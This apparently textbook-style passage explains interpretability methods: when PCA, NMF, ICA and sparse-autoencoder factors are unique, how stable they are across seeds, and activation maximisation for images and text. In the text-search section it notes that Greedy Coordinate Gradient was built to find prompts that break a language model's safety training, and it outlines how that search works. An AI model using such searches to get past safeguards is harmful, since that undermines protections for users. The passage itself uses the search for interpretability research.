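Requiring orthogonal factors of length 1 does not make PCA unique. If M is a rotation, the new factors still meet both conditions and the error is the same. PCA also ranks its components by variance, which leaves only the sign of each component free, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal.

The eigenvalues depend on how often each kind of input occurs, so changing the mix of inputs can reorder the components even though the features stay the same:

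| Copies of f1 alone, f2 alone, both, neither | Variance along (1, 1, 1)/√3 | Variance along (1, 0, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the second row, the two components swap places. In the third row, every direction in their plane has the same variance. The first component could then be f1, scaled to length 1, with (−1, 2, 5)/√30 as the second. The first could equally be f2, but no solution contains both because f1 and f2 aren't at right angles. Software will return one of these pairs without warning that the others were just as good.

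Exact ties are rare in real data, but eigenvalues that are close together cause a milder form of the same problem. Researchers compute the components from a sample of inputs, and another sample would give a slightly different covariance matrix. Chandler Davis and William Kahan showed in 1970 that the effect on the components depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. In a simpler version, which Yi Yu, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth published in 2015, the angle θ between a component computed from the sample and the true one satisfies

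sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / δ

Here C is the true covariance matrix and Ĉ is its estimate from the sample. The norm ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction, and δ is the gap between the component's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.

For example, suppose that sampling error adds a covariance of 0.1 between the coefficients of the two components in the made-up layer. If the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 1, both components turn by about 11 degrees. If they are 1.05 and 1, the same error turns them by 38 degrees. The plane that contains the two components doesn't move in either case. A group of components can therefore be reliable even when the individual components are not, provided there is a clear gap between the group's smallest eigenvalue and the next one down. Before naming the seventh component, for example, a researcher should check the gaps between its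 eigenvalue and those of the sixth and eighth.

Some researchers rotate the components they have kept. The most common method, varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, favours components with a few large entries and many small ones. If the components have length 1, this means maximising the sum of the fourth powers of their entries. In the made-up layer, varimax turns the components by 45 degrees and returns (0.91, 0.41, −0.09) and (−0.09, 0.41, 0.91), each about 6 degrees from f1 or f2. It can't return f1 and f2 exactly because they are 78 degrees apart and the rotated components stay at 90 degrees to each other. The rotated components fit the table no better than the original ones. They are closer to the features only because f1 and f2 are sparse, and varimax favours sparse components.

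### When NMF is unique

An exact rule exists for NMF with two factors. According to Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a perfect fit is unique, up to the order and lengths of the factors, if and only if it meets two conditions:

- each factor has a neuron that is active in it and inactive in the other factor;
- each factor occurs in an input that doesn't contain the other factor.

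The made-up layer meets both conditions. Neuron 1 belongs only to f1 and neuron 3 only to f2, and each feature appears alone in at least one input.

A small change to the features breaks the first condition. Let f1 = (2, 1, 1) and f2 = (1, 1, 2), so that every neuron responds to both. Subtracting half of each factor from the other now gives (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5). These have no negative entries and reproduce the four inputs exactly, with the same coefficients as the mixed factors in the first table, so they are a valid NMF solution. Every pair in between, such as the one we get by subtracting a quarter instead of a half, also reproduces the inputs exactly. Which pair the algorithm returns depends on its starting point.

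With more factors, a similar condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. If factor 1 is active on every neuron where factor 2 is active, we can subtract a little of factor 2 from factor 1 without making any entry negative, and raise factor 2's coefficients to compensate. The same applies to inputs. If every picture of a wheel also showed a road, we could add a little of the road factor to the wheel factor and lower the road factor's coefficients in those pictures.

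Two better-known conditions are sufficient for uniqueness, and both are easiest to picture with three factors. Once the activations of each input and the entries of each factor are rescaled to add up to 1, each input is a point inside a triangle with the three factors at its corners, and its position shows its mixture of factors. NMF has to find a triangle that encloses all the points without leaving the region where every activation is non-negative. If there is spare room between the points and the edge of that region, many triangles fit.

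*Separability* requires a point at every corner, so that each factor occurs alone in at least one input. The *sufficiently scattered condition* is weaker. The shape spanned by the points must cover slightly more than the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle, but the points don't have to reach the corners. This still requires some points on every side, where one factor is absent. With k factors, each factor must be missing from at least k − 1 inputs.

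For ordinary NMF, both the inputs and the neurons have to meet one of these conditions. One side isn't enough for the changed features above, where each feature occurs alone in some input but no neuron belongs to only one feature. Gillis and Rajkó note that most datasets fail separability on both sides, and that checking the sufficiently scattered condition is NP-hard in general.

Some factors can be unique when others are not, which Gillis and Rajkó call partial identifiability. In the made-up layer with only the two inputs that contain f1, NMF had to return f1 as one factor, but the other factor could vary within a range.

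### Choosing the tightest fit

If constraints leave several exact solutions, we can use a different objective to choose among them. One option is to assume separability and use as factors the inputs that no mixture of the others can reproduce. With the changed features, this recovers (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), which ordinary NMF isn't guaranteed to do. Another option is to choose the smallest triangle that encloses the points, which keeps the factors as close to the data as possible.

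Fu, Huang and colleagues used 1,683 news articles to compare a method with a uniqueness guarantee to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a classic topic model without a known guarantee. The guaranteed method returned five clean lists of words, including one for the 1998 White House scandal and one for a car workers' strike in Michigan. LDA spread words about the scandal over several topics and mixed words about the strike with words about a school shooting. A single example can't show that uniqueness caused the difference, but the theory predicts this kind of mixing.

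The choice of objective matters even more for semi-NMF, whose factors may have negative entries. In the original layer, semi-NMF allows the mixed factors (2, 0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5, 2) because their coefficients are all non-negative. Subtracting any share t below 1 of each factor from the other also works, and as t approaches 1 the two factors become almost opposite.

Limiting the number of neurons per factor doesn't always make the factors unique. With at most two neurons per factor, the original layer still has three exact solutions: f1 and f2; f1 and (−2, 0, 2); and f2 and (2, 0, −2). In the third, the input with f1 alone is the sum of the two factors.

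Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that a minimum-volume objective can restore uniqueness:

minimise det(VᵀV) subject to A = UVᵀ, U ≥ 0 and each column of U adding up to 1

The determinant grows as the factors get longer or their directions become more different. Fixing the column sums prevents the method from shrinking the factors and enlarging the coefficients to match. The solution is unique if the coefficients are sufficiently scattered and no factor is a combination of the others, whatever the signs of the factors' entries. In the made-up layer, the determinant is 384 for f1 and f2 and 3,456 for the mixed pair, so the objective selects f1 and f2.

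These results assume a perfect fit, which is never possible with real activations. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, explain that the sufficiently scattered condition is not enough when there is noise, because however small the noise, the minimum-volume factors of some tables are far from the true ones. They proved that the method tolerates noise if the points spread further towards the corners. The error in the factors is then at most proportional to the square root of the noise level, or to the noise level itself if the points almost reach the corners. The guarantee covers only small amounts of noise, and the permitted amount falls steeply as the number of factors grows. NMF's reconstruction errors on ResNet50 were large, so we can conclude little from these theorems about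 the factors it found there.

### Independent and sparse features

ICA chooses a rotation using the shape of the coefficients' distributions. This fails if two or more features have coefficients that follow a bell curve, because independent bell-curve coefficients with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that ICA can recover the features, except for their order, length and sign, if they are independent, combine linearly, are no more numerous than the neurons and include at most one whose coefficients follow a bell curve.

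ICA also gives a unique answer where PCA left a tie. On the table with 3, 3, 2 and 2 copies, the distribution is furthest from a bell curve along (0.91, 0.41, −0.09) and (−0.09, 0.41, 0.91), the same directions that varimax returned. These directions are slightly wrong because the features aren't independent. Each feature occurs in half of the inputs, so if they were independent, both would occur together in 25% of inputs, but they do so in only 20%.

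SAEs often have more factors than the layer has neurons, so Comon's result doesn't apply to them. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) discusses a classical result that covers this case. Suppose each input contains at most s features, and every combination of s features occurs in a wide range of amounts. The factors are then unique, up to order and scale, if every set of 2s factors is linearly independent, meaning that no factor in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

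The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same activation. Each uses at most s factors, so their difference uses at most 2s and must equal zero. If those factors are linearly independent, every coefficient in the difference is zero and the two explanations are the same. The factors themselves can be found from where their combinations overlap. For example, activations from inputs with features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, activations from inputs with features 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet along the direction of feature 1.

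The condition fails if we add (2, 2, 2) as a third factor in the made-up layer and allow two factors per input. The third factor is the sum of f1 and f2, so the input with both features can be explained either by f1 and f2 together or by the third factor alone.

Training an SAE does not enforce this condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it afterwards, although an exact check is NP-hard. A quicker test uses the largest cosine similarity μ between any two factors, because every set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ factors is independent. For the SAE that Fel, Wang and colleagues trained on DINOv2, with eight active factors per token, μ would have to be below 0.07. But among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, some pairs would have a similarity of about 0.2, so an SAE of this size would probably fail the quick test even if it met the condition. Even if it passed, its factors would be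 guaranteed unique only among models that meet the condition and describe the activations exactly.

### A general test for uniqueness

Squires and Ravikumar also show that results like these follow from one general argument. In their model, a hidden process first sets the amount of each concept in an input, and a mixing rule then turns these amounts into activations. Each method makes assumptions about both steps. For example, ICA and SAEs both assume linear mixing, but ICA assumes that the amounts are independent, while SAEs assume that they are sparse.

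Suppose two models predict exactly the same activations. Under fairly general conditions, some transformation must turn the concepts of one model into those of the other. After the transformation, the concept amounts and the mixing rule must each still satisfy the assumptions made about them. To test for uniqueness, we find the transformations that both sets of assumptions allow. If these only reorder and rescale the concepts, the concepts are identifiable.

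If ICA assumed only linear mixing, we could transform the factors by any invertible matrix. Requiring the amounts to be independent with a variance of 1 leaves only rotations and reflections, and excluding amounts that follow a bell curve leaves only changes of order and sign. The same reasoning applies to NMF on the made-up layer. Subtracting half of each factor from the other keeps the coefficients non-negative but not the factors, so NMF doesn't allow it.

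The argument also covers some kinds of noise, if the assumptions specify the noise in enough detail. Suppose that a neuron is on for half of all inputs. A concept might be present in half of the inputs and always switch the neuron on, or it might be present in three-quarters of them and switch the neuron on two-thirds of the time. The neuron's activations are the same in both cases, so no amount of data from this neuron could distinguish them. But when the neuron is off, the concept is certainly absent in the first case and has a 50% chance of being present in the second. Squires and Ravikumar show that their argument works for Gaussian noise with a known covariance.

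It also applies to mixtures of bell-shaped clouds, which are identifiable if no two clouds are the same. In the ideal case, then, the data determine the centre and shape of every region in the mixture of factor analysers that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues fitted to language models. They don't determine the individual axes within a region, because a bell-shaped cloud looks the same whichever way we rotate the coordinates that describe it. An interpretation of a single axis, such as the one that promoted "League" and "Football", therefore depends on how the software chose the rotation.

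### Stability in image classifiers

Researchers can't check most of these conditions on a real network, but they can measure whether a method returns the same factors twice. Fel, Boutin and colleagues did this for PCA, k-means and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. Each cell lists the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

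| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60, 0.54, 0.73 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.44, 0.64 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.16 |
| Distance between real and rebuilt distributions (lower is better) | 0.47, 0.17, 0.24 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.21, 0.24 |
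| Distance from the nearest real activations (lower is better) | 2.44, 0.36, 0.16 | 1.76, 0.29, 0.15 | 1.98, 0.29, 0.15 |

The text and the table use opposite measures of sparsity. The text defines it as the share of coefficients that are not zero, which would give PCA a score of 1. The table lists 0 for PCA and 0.95 for k-means, so it must show the share that are zero. K-means uses one factor per input, so at a rank of 20, 95% of its coefficients would be zero.

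The last two rows measure whether the rebuilt activations look like real ones. The first compares the two sets as a whole, and the second compares each rebuilt activation with its nearest real neighbours. K-means does best on the second, or ties with NMF, because its reconstructions are cluster averages. PCA can produce negative activations that the layer could never output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance. It is first or joint first on only some of the measures, but it is close to the best on the others, except for sparsity and stability, where k-means is clearly better.

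To measure stability, they ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the factors from different subsets as well as possible and compared each pair by cosine similarity. Lower scores are better, so the score is presumably 1 minus the cosine. They call PCA "highly unstable", but the measure may exaggerate this, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and they describe matching factors regardless of order but don't mention sign. If half of the components changed sign between subsets and were otherwise identical, the score would be about 0.5, worse than any PCA result in the table. Many programs choose signs by a fixed rule, which would make sign changes less common but not eliminate them.

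The measure may also favour k-means and NMF. Their factors have no negative entries on these layers, so even two unrelated factors usually have a positive cosine similarity. In the made-up layer, f1 and (1, 1, 1) have a similarity of 0.77. All the k-means centres for one class may resemble the average activation for that class, which would make them look stable even if the clusters changed. By contrast, two different components from the same PCA always have a similarity of zero. A fairer test would ignore the sign of PCA's components and compare each method's score with the similarity between unrelated factors from that method.

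### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds and sizes

An SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose changed only the seed and found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues report that the overlap is often below 50%. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear across seeds, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more.

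The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a strict definition. It matches the features of two SAEs once by their read directions and once by their write directions, and counts a pair as shared only if both matchings produce it with similarities above 0.7. The paper ignores the sign of the similarities, which would be right for PCA but is lenient for most SAEs. The coefficients in most SAEs can't be negative, so opposite write directions represent different things.

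The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed information. But the features of larger SAEs could still be broken down further. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the write directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither the small nor the large SAE therefore gives a definitive list of features.

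*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained with different seeds can recover the same subspace even when their individual features differ. PCA does the same when two eigenvalues are equal, because the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. If SAEs often behave this way, a group of related features is better evidence about a network than any one of them. Barez and colleagues also note that broad clusters of features may be more consistent across seeds.

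Features that change between seeds can still be real, however. If a layer represents more features than the SAE has room for, each training run may learn a different selection of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* built SAEs from a pool of features found in several runs. After tuning, SAEs made from more stable features explained more of the variation in the activations, so choosing stable features need not make reconstruction worse. Training several SAEs takes more compute, though.

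*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the factors are fairly stable in some settings, but the coefficients that the encoder assigns to each input often vary between runs. Two SAEs could then have the same direction for a concept but detect it in different sentences. A researcher who uses features to monitor a model would need both the factors and the coefficients to be stable.

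### Unique under the wrong assumption

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines identifiability as stability between runs, because nobody knows the true concepts in a real network. It treats stability as a minimum requirement. If two runs give different factors, at least one has failed to find the true ones, but two runs can agree on the wrong factors.

The made-up layer gives an extreme example. Suppose that the network really builds its activations from (2, 0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5, 2), with the coefficients in the first table of this section. The activations are the same as before, and none of them is negative. NMF has only one perfect solution for these activations, f1 and f2. New starting points or more copies of the inputs would not change that solution, so the factors would pass every test of stability and still be wrong. The error comes from assuming that features can only add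 to a neuron's activation, and nothing in the activations shows that this assumption is false. We would need other evidence to find the mistake, such as how later layers respond when we change the amount of one factor.

The other methods carry the same risk. PCA's components for the original table are stable but match neither feature, and ICA assumes independence, which topics and words in real text often lack. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what their theory implies when no model that satisfies its assumptions matches the activations exactly, as is usual in real networks.

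## How activation maximisation makes a picture of a unit or direction

A factorisation returns each direction as a list of numbers, which doesn't show what kind of input the direction responds to. Activation maximisation, the search method behind most feature visualisations, finds an input that strongly activates the direction and that people can look at. The search is simple for images, and most of the research has gone into preventing it from producing images that people can't interpret.

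### Gradient ascent on the input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of photographs. They kept the network's weights fixed and looked for

x* = arg max f(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and ρ is a fixed length for the image. Without this limit, there may be no maximum. If a unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two pixels, for example, doubling both pixels always doubles the activation. If the length has to be 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5. This input is a scaled copy of the weights (3, 4), so for a unit in the first layer the method just returns the weights.

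Deeper units have no such formula, so the search climbs in small steps:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

The gradient ∂f/∂x measures how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the step size. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled the image to the average length of real examples after every step, and stopped when the activation was barely rising.

Gradient ascent can end at a local maximum. To check for this, one study ran the search from nine random starts. To the researchers' surprise, most of them led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. We can't count on such agreement in larger classifiers, where one unit may respond to several very different patterns.

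The target can also be a whole channel or an output class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better pictures of classes by maximising the logit, the class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities, than by maximising the probability. With two classes whose logits are a and b, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Lowering b by 3 raises this probability as much as raising a by 3, so a search that maximises the probability can succeed by removing evidence for the other class. The paper also suggests that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

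### Why the unconstrained result is noise

On a modern image classifier, this search usually produces fine, meaningless noise that activates the unit strongly. One reason is that an image has so many pixels. For example, a unit might add up the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other number by 0.01 would be almost invisible, but it would increase the activation by about 1,505, as much as changing 1,505 of the numbers across their full range of 0 to 1.

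The network's design adds to the problem. Many classifiers shrink the image as they process it, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. Olah and colleagues found that these steps create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which gradient ascent then adds to the image. The resulting pictures seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. A long search often reveals some of what the unit detects in real images, but the noise dominates.

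### Making the picture more natural

The oldest remedies penalise fine detail. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. If we square these differences and add them up, the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 5, and the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The second row is a clean edge, so the penalty also discourages edges. Blurring the image after every step similarly reduces fine detail but softens edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) reports clearer images from combining several constraints.

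Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions. Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so noise that raised the activation may then lower it. A dog's face is still recognisable after the same shift. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

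They also changed what the search adjusts. Instead of pixels, it adjusts the waves that add up to the image:

x = F⁻¹(w × z)

Here z holds the numbers the search changes, w gives each wave a fixed scale, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves into pixels. Low-frequency waves, which make up the broad shapes in an image, get a larger w because they are stronger in natural images. If one wave has ten times the scale of another, the same image gradient moves it 100 times as far, because the scale multiplies both the gradient passed from the image to z and the change passed from z back to the image.

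PCA on natural images returns sine waves like those in the Fourier basis, so scaling the Fourier waves is a form of whitening. Olah and colleagues also removed the correlations between colours. Changing the coordinates doesn't move the maxima, but it can lead the search to a different one. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pictures improved because the search reached a different maximum or just because it was faster.

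*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied a similar Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In MobileNet, a small classifier, the pictures showed edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and grids in the middle layers, and patterns resembling fur and eyes in the later layers. The transformer's pictures of output classes were more diffuse than the convolutional networks' pictures.

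The strongest constraint is a learned prior, usually a second network, G, trained to generate realistic images. The search adjusts G's input z to maximise f(G(z)). *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes the resulting images as looking "almost real". However, a realistic detail may come from G rather than from the network under study.

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a range, with no constraint at one end and dataset examples at the other:

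| Method | What it offers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | can find responses that no dataset contains | the result is mostly noise |
| Penalty on fine detail | less noise | weakens real edges and textures |
| Random shifts and rotations | a pattern that survives small changes | may still look unlike any real object |
| Learned prior | realistic images | the prior may supply the details |
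| Dataset examples | real inputs, at many levels of activation | may include things that only occur alongside the feature |

Suppose a unit detects beaks, and its most activating photographs all show birds on grass. A researcher who saw only these photographs might think the unit detects grass. Optimisation favours adding grass to an image only if grass itself raises the activation. However, photographs show inputs the network will receive in use, and those with medium activations may reveal a second feature the unit responds to that is absent from the most activating photographs.

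### Several pictures of one unit

A single optimised image can mislead even if it is clear. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. They then optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

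To measure the difference between two images, they first compute a Gram matrix for each:

G = AᵀA

Here A is the activation matrix of a single image, with one row per position and one column per channel. Each entry of G measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is

−Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

where the cosine treats each matrix as one long vector. The search maximises this term together with the activation. Because G adds up over positions, moving the same object to another part of the image doesn't count as a difference.

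For another unit, this method produced several types of ball. For a third, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which is strong evidence that the unit is polysemantic. But pushing the pictures to differ can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and it doesn't sort the results into natural groups. The pictures of balls did not separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Researchers can get cleaner groups by clustering the activations of real images and optimising one picture for each cluster, but the dataset limits which groups they can find.

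### What to maximise when the target is a factor

The obvious objective for a factor v is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector at one position in the image. This can favour the wrong input. Suppose that NMF has correctly returned f1 = (2, 1, 0) in the made-up layer, where f2 is (0, 1, 2). We can compare three objectives on the inputs:

| Input contains | Dot product with f1 | Dot product × cosine | Read direction (5, 2, −1)/12 |
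|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| f2 alone | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| both | 6 | 4.65 | 1 |

The dot product is higher for the input with both features than for the one with f1 alone, because f2 also activates neuron 2. A picture made by maximising the dot product would probably contain some f2, which a viewer might mistake for part of the factor.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used an objective that gives more weight to the angle between h and v:

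(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine similarity. With n = 1, the input with f1 alone scores 5 and the other input scores 4.65. With n = 4, the power used in the accompanying notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, the scores are 5 and 2.16. The cosine penalises everything in the activation that doesn't point along v, so the objective favours an input that contains only the factor. For some factors, no such natural input may exist.

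The read direction gives both inputs a score of 1, which is the amount of f1 they contain. With this objective, adding f2 neither raises nor lowers the score. The read direction is not unique, because the vector (½, 0, 0) gives the same scores everywhere in the plane that contains these inputs. A search can leave that plane, however. If it found an image with the activations (4, 0, 0), the original read direction would give a score of 1.67 and the second vector would give 2, so two read directions that are equally accurate on the original inputs could produce different pictures.

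Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activation space improves the pictures, though they didn't fully understand why. The difference between read and write directions offers a plausible explanation. The formula that Doumanoglou and colleagues use to get from a read direction to its write direction amounts to multiplying by the covariance matrix of the activations, up to length. Multiplying a write direction by the inverse of that matrix therefore turns it into a read direction. In the made-up layer, this turns f1 into a multiple of (5, 2, −1)/12. (The covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse here, so we use the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the one direction without variance.)

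Because the notebook doesn't subtract the average activations before whitening, it penalises f2 instead of ignoring it. On the made-up layer, it gives scores of 2.67 for f1 alone, 1.33 for both and −1.33 for f2 alone. Penalising f2 would make the picture of f1 purer. But whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, where the estimated covariance may be mostly sampling error.

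### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

The Fourier method works well on older classifiers such as VGG but less well on newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that its pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer had a far larger share of their energy in high spatial frequencies than real photographs do.

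Their method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude r to its average over real images and lets the search change only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Changing only the phases can alter an image a great deal. For example, the rows of pixels (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) contain the same waves at the same strengths and differ only in phase. Experiments on human vision suggest that people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the length of the image, which is the constraint that Erhan and colleagues used. Besides the fixed magnitudes, MACO needs only random crops and a little added noise. It also averages the gradients from all the steps to find the regions that mattered most to the search, and makes the rest of the picture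 transparent.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues made pictures of 500 ImageNet classes for each of three classifiers and checked how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class:

| Pictures made from | MACO | Fourier method |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

The ranges cover the six other classifiers, and MACO did better on every one. Its pictures also produced activations in the networks that were closer to those from real images of the class. In a study with 174 people, MACO helped participants predict which images would activate a unit, while the Fourier method was not significantly better than no picture.

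More natural pictures activate the target less. For FlexiViT, MACO's pictures reached an average logit of 5.1. Without the crops, noise and transparency, this rose to 11.7, but the network's responses to the pictures were less like its responses to real images. The fixed magnitudes can also hide part of what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to unusually fine stripes, for example, MACO can't raise the fast waves to the strength that would activate it most.

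### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses a set of reference images instead of maximising the activation. These can be, for example, photographs of one class or the image patches that most activate a unit. The method adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations at all positions in the new image and in a reference, then compares the two lists. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0, 4 and 2 at four positions of the new image, and 0, 5, 1 and 0 in the reference. Sorted, these are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 0, 1, 5. The new image's four positions therefore get the targets 1, 0, 5 and 0, which replace three fairly strong responses with one very strong one. This discourages the repeated eyes and faces that often fill optimised images, without fixing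 the object's position.

Matching every activation would also copy the grass behind the birds. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target unit.

Görgün and colleagues tested pictures of ImageNet classes with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. The figures are the percentages of pictures for which CLIP's first choice was correct. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics. They had no results for it on the last three classifiers.

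| Classifier | Fourier method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to recognise, and a study with 58 people supports this. But MACO's scores depend heavily on the set-up. In the VITAL study, ResNet50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO pictures made from it, whereas in the MACO study other classifiers correctly classified at least 82% of those made from the closely related ResNetV2.

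Testing whether pictures are recognisable also favours a method that starts from real images of the thing to be recognised. VITAL is close to the dataset end of the range, so its pictures can include things that merely accompany a feature in the reference images, although the relevance scores should reduce this. It is also less likely to reveal a response that none of the reference images produces, and finding such responses was one of the main reasons for optimising an image.

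### Searching for text

A search over images can change pixel values in small steps, which isn't possible with words. Language models turn each token into a vector, called an embedding, which can change gradually. However, the optimised vector usually falls between the embeddings of real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest one may lose most of the activation.

Most current methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that break a model's safety training. GCG represents each token as a row with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a single 1. The gradient of the activation with respect to this row estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the activation. GCG then runs the model on prompts made with a random selection of the most promising replacements and keeps the prompt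 with the highest activation. The gradient estimate is rough because it assumes that the activation changes linearly, even though swapping a token is a large change.

The prompts it finds are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore subtracted a penalty for unlikely text:

f(t) − λ · (average of −log p over the tokens of prompt t)

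where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. No single λ suits every neuron, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maintains eight prompts with different values of λ.

In one test, researchers searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B continue with "dog" but did not contain that word. With a fairly fluent prompt, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", the logit for "dog" was 0.97 above the next-highest logit. With a prompt that had almost no grammar, the margin was 4.62.

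EPO also found inputs that a dataset search would probably miss. One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO's prompts showed that it responds even more strongly to "i.e. for example" and also responds to the misspelling "exmaple". The neuron may be adding up evidence from several phrases. But across 60 random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Prompts of many other kinds could produce activations of up to 5, so a single run could easily have missed the neuron's main pattern.

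Part of the problem is that changing one token at a time may never lead from one good sentence to a better one. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ways to change several tokens at once, and tests methods on 205 SAE features, among other tasks. In one, a language model periodically rewrites EPO's best prompts. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and uses a model that fills gaps in text to replace most of the rest. Both balanced activation and fluency better than EPO alone.

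One comparison raises doubts about whether fluency is needed. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested four search methods on 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search, which builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves several separate groups of prompts, using both GCG's swaps and the model's likely tokens. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features, EPO on 79% and beam search alone on 84%.

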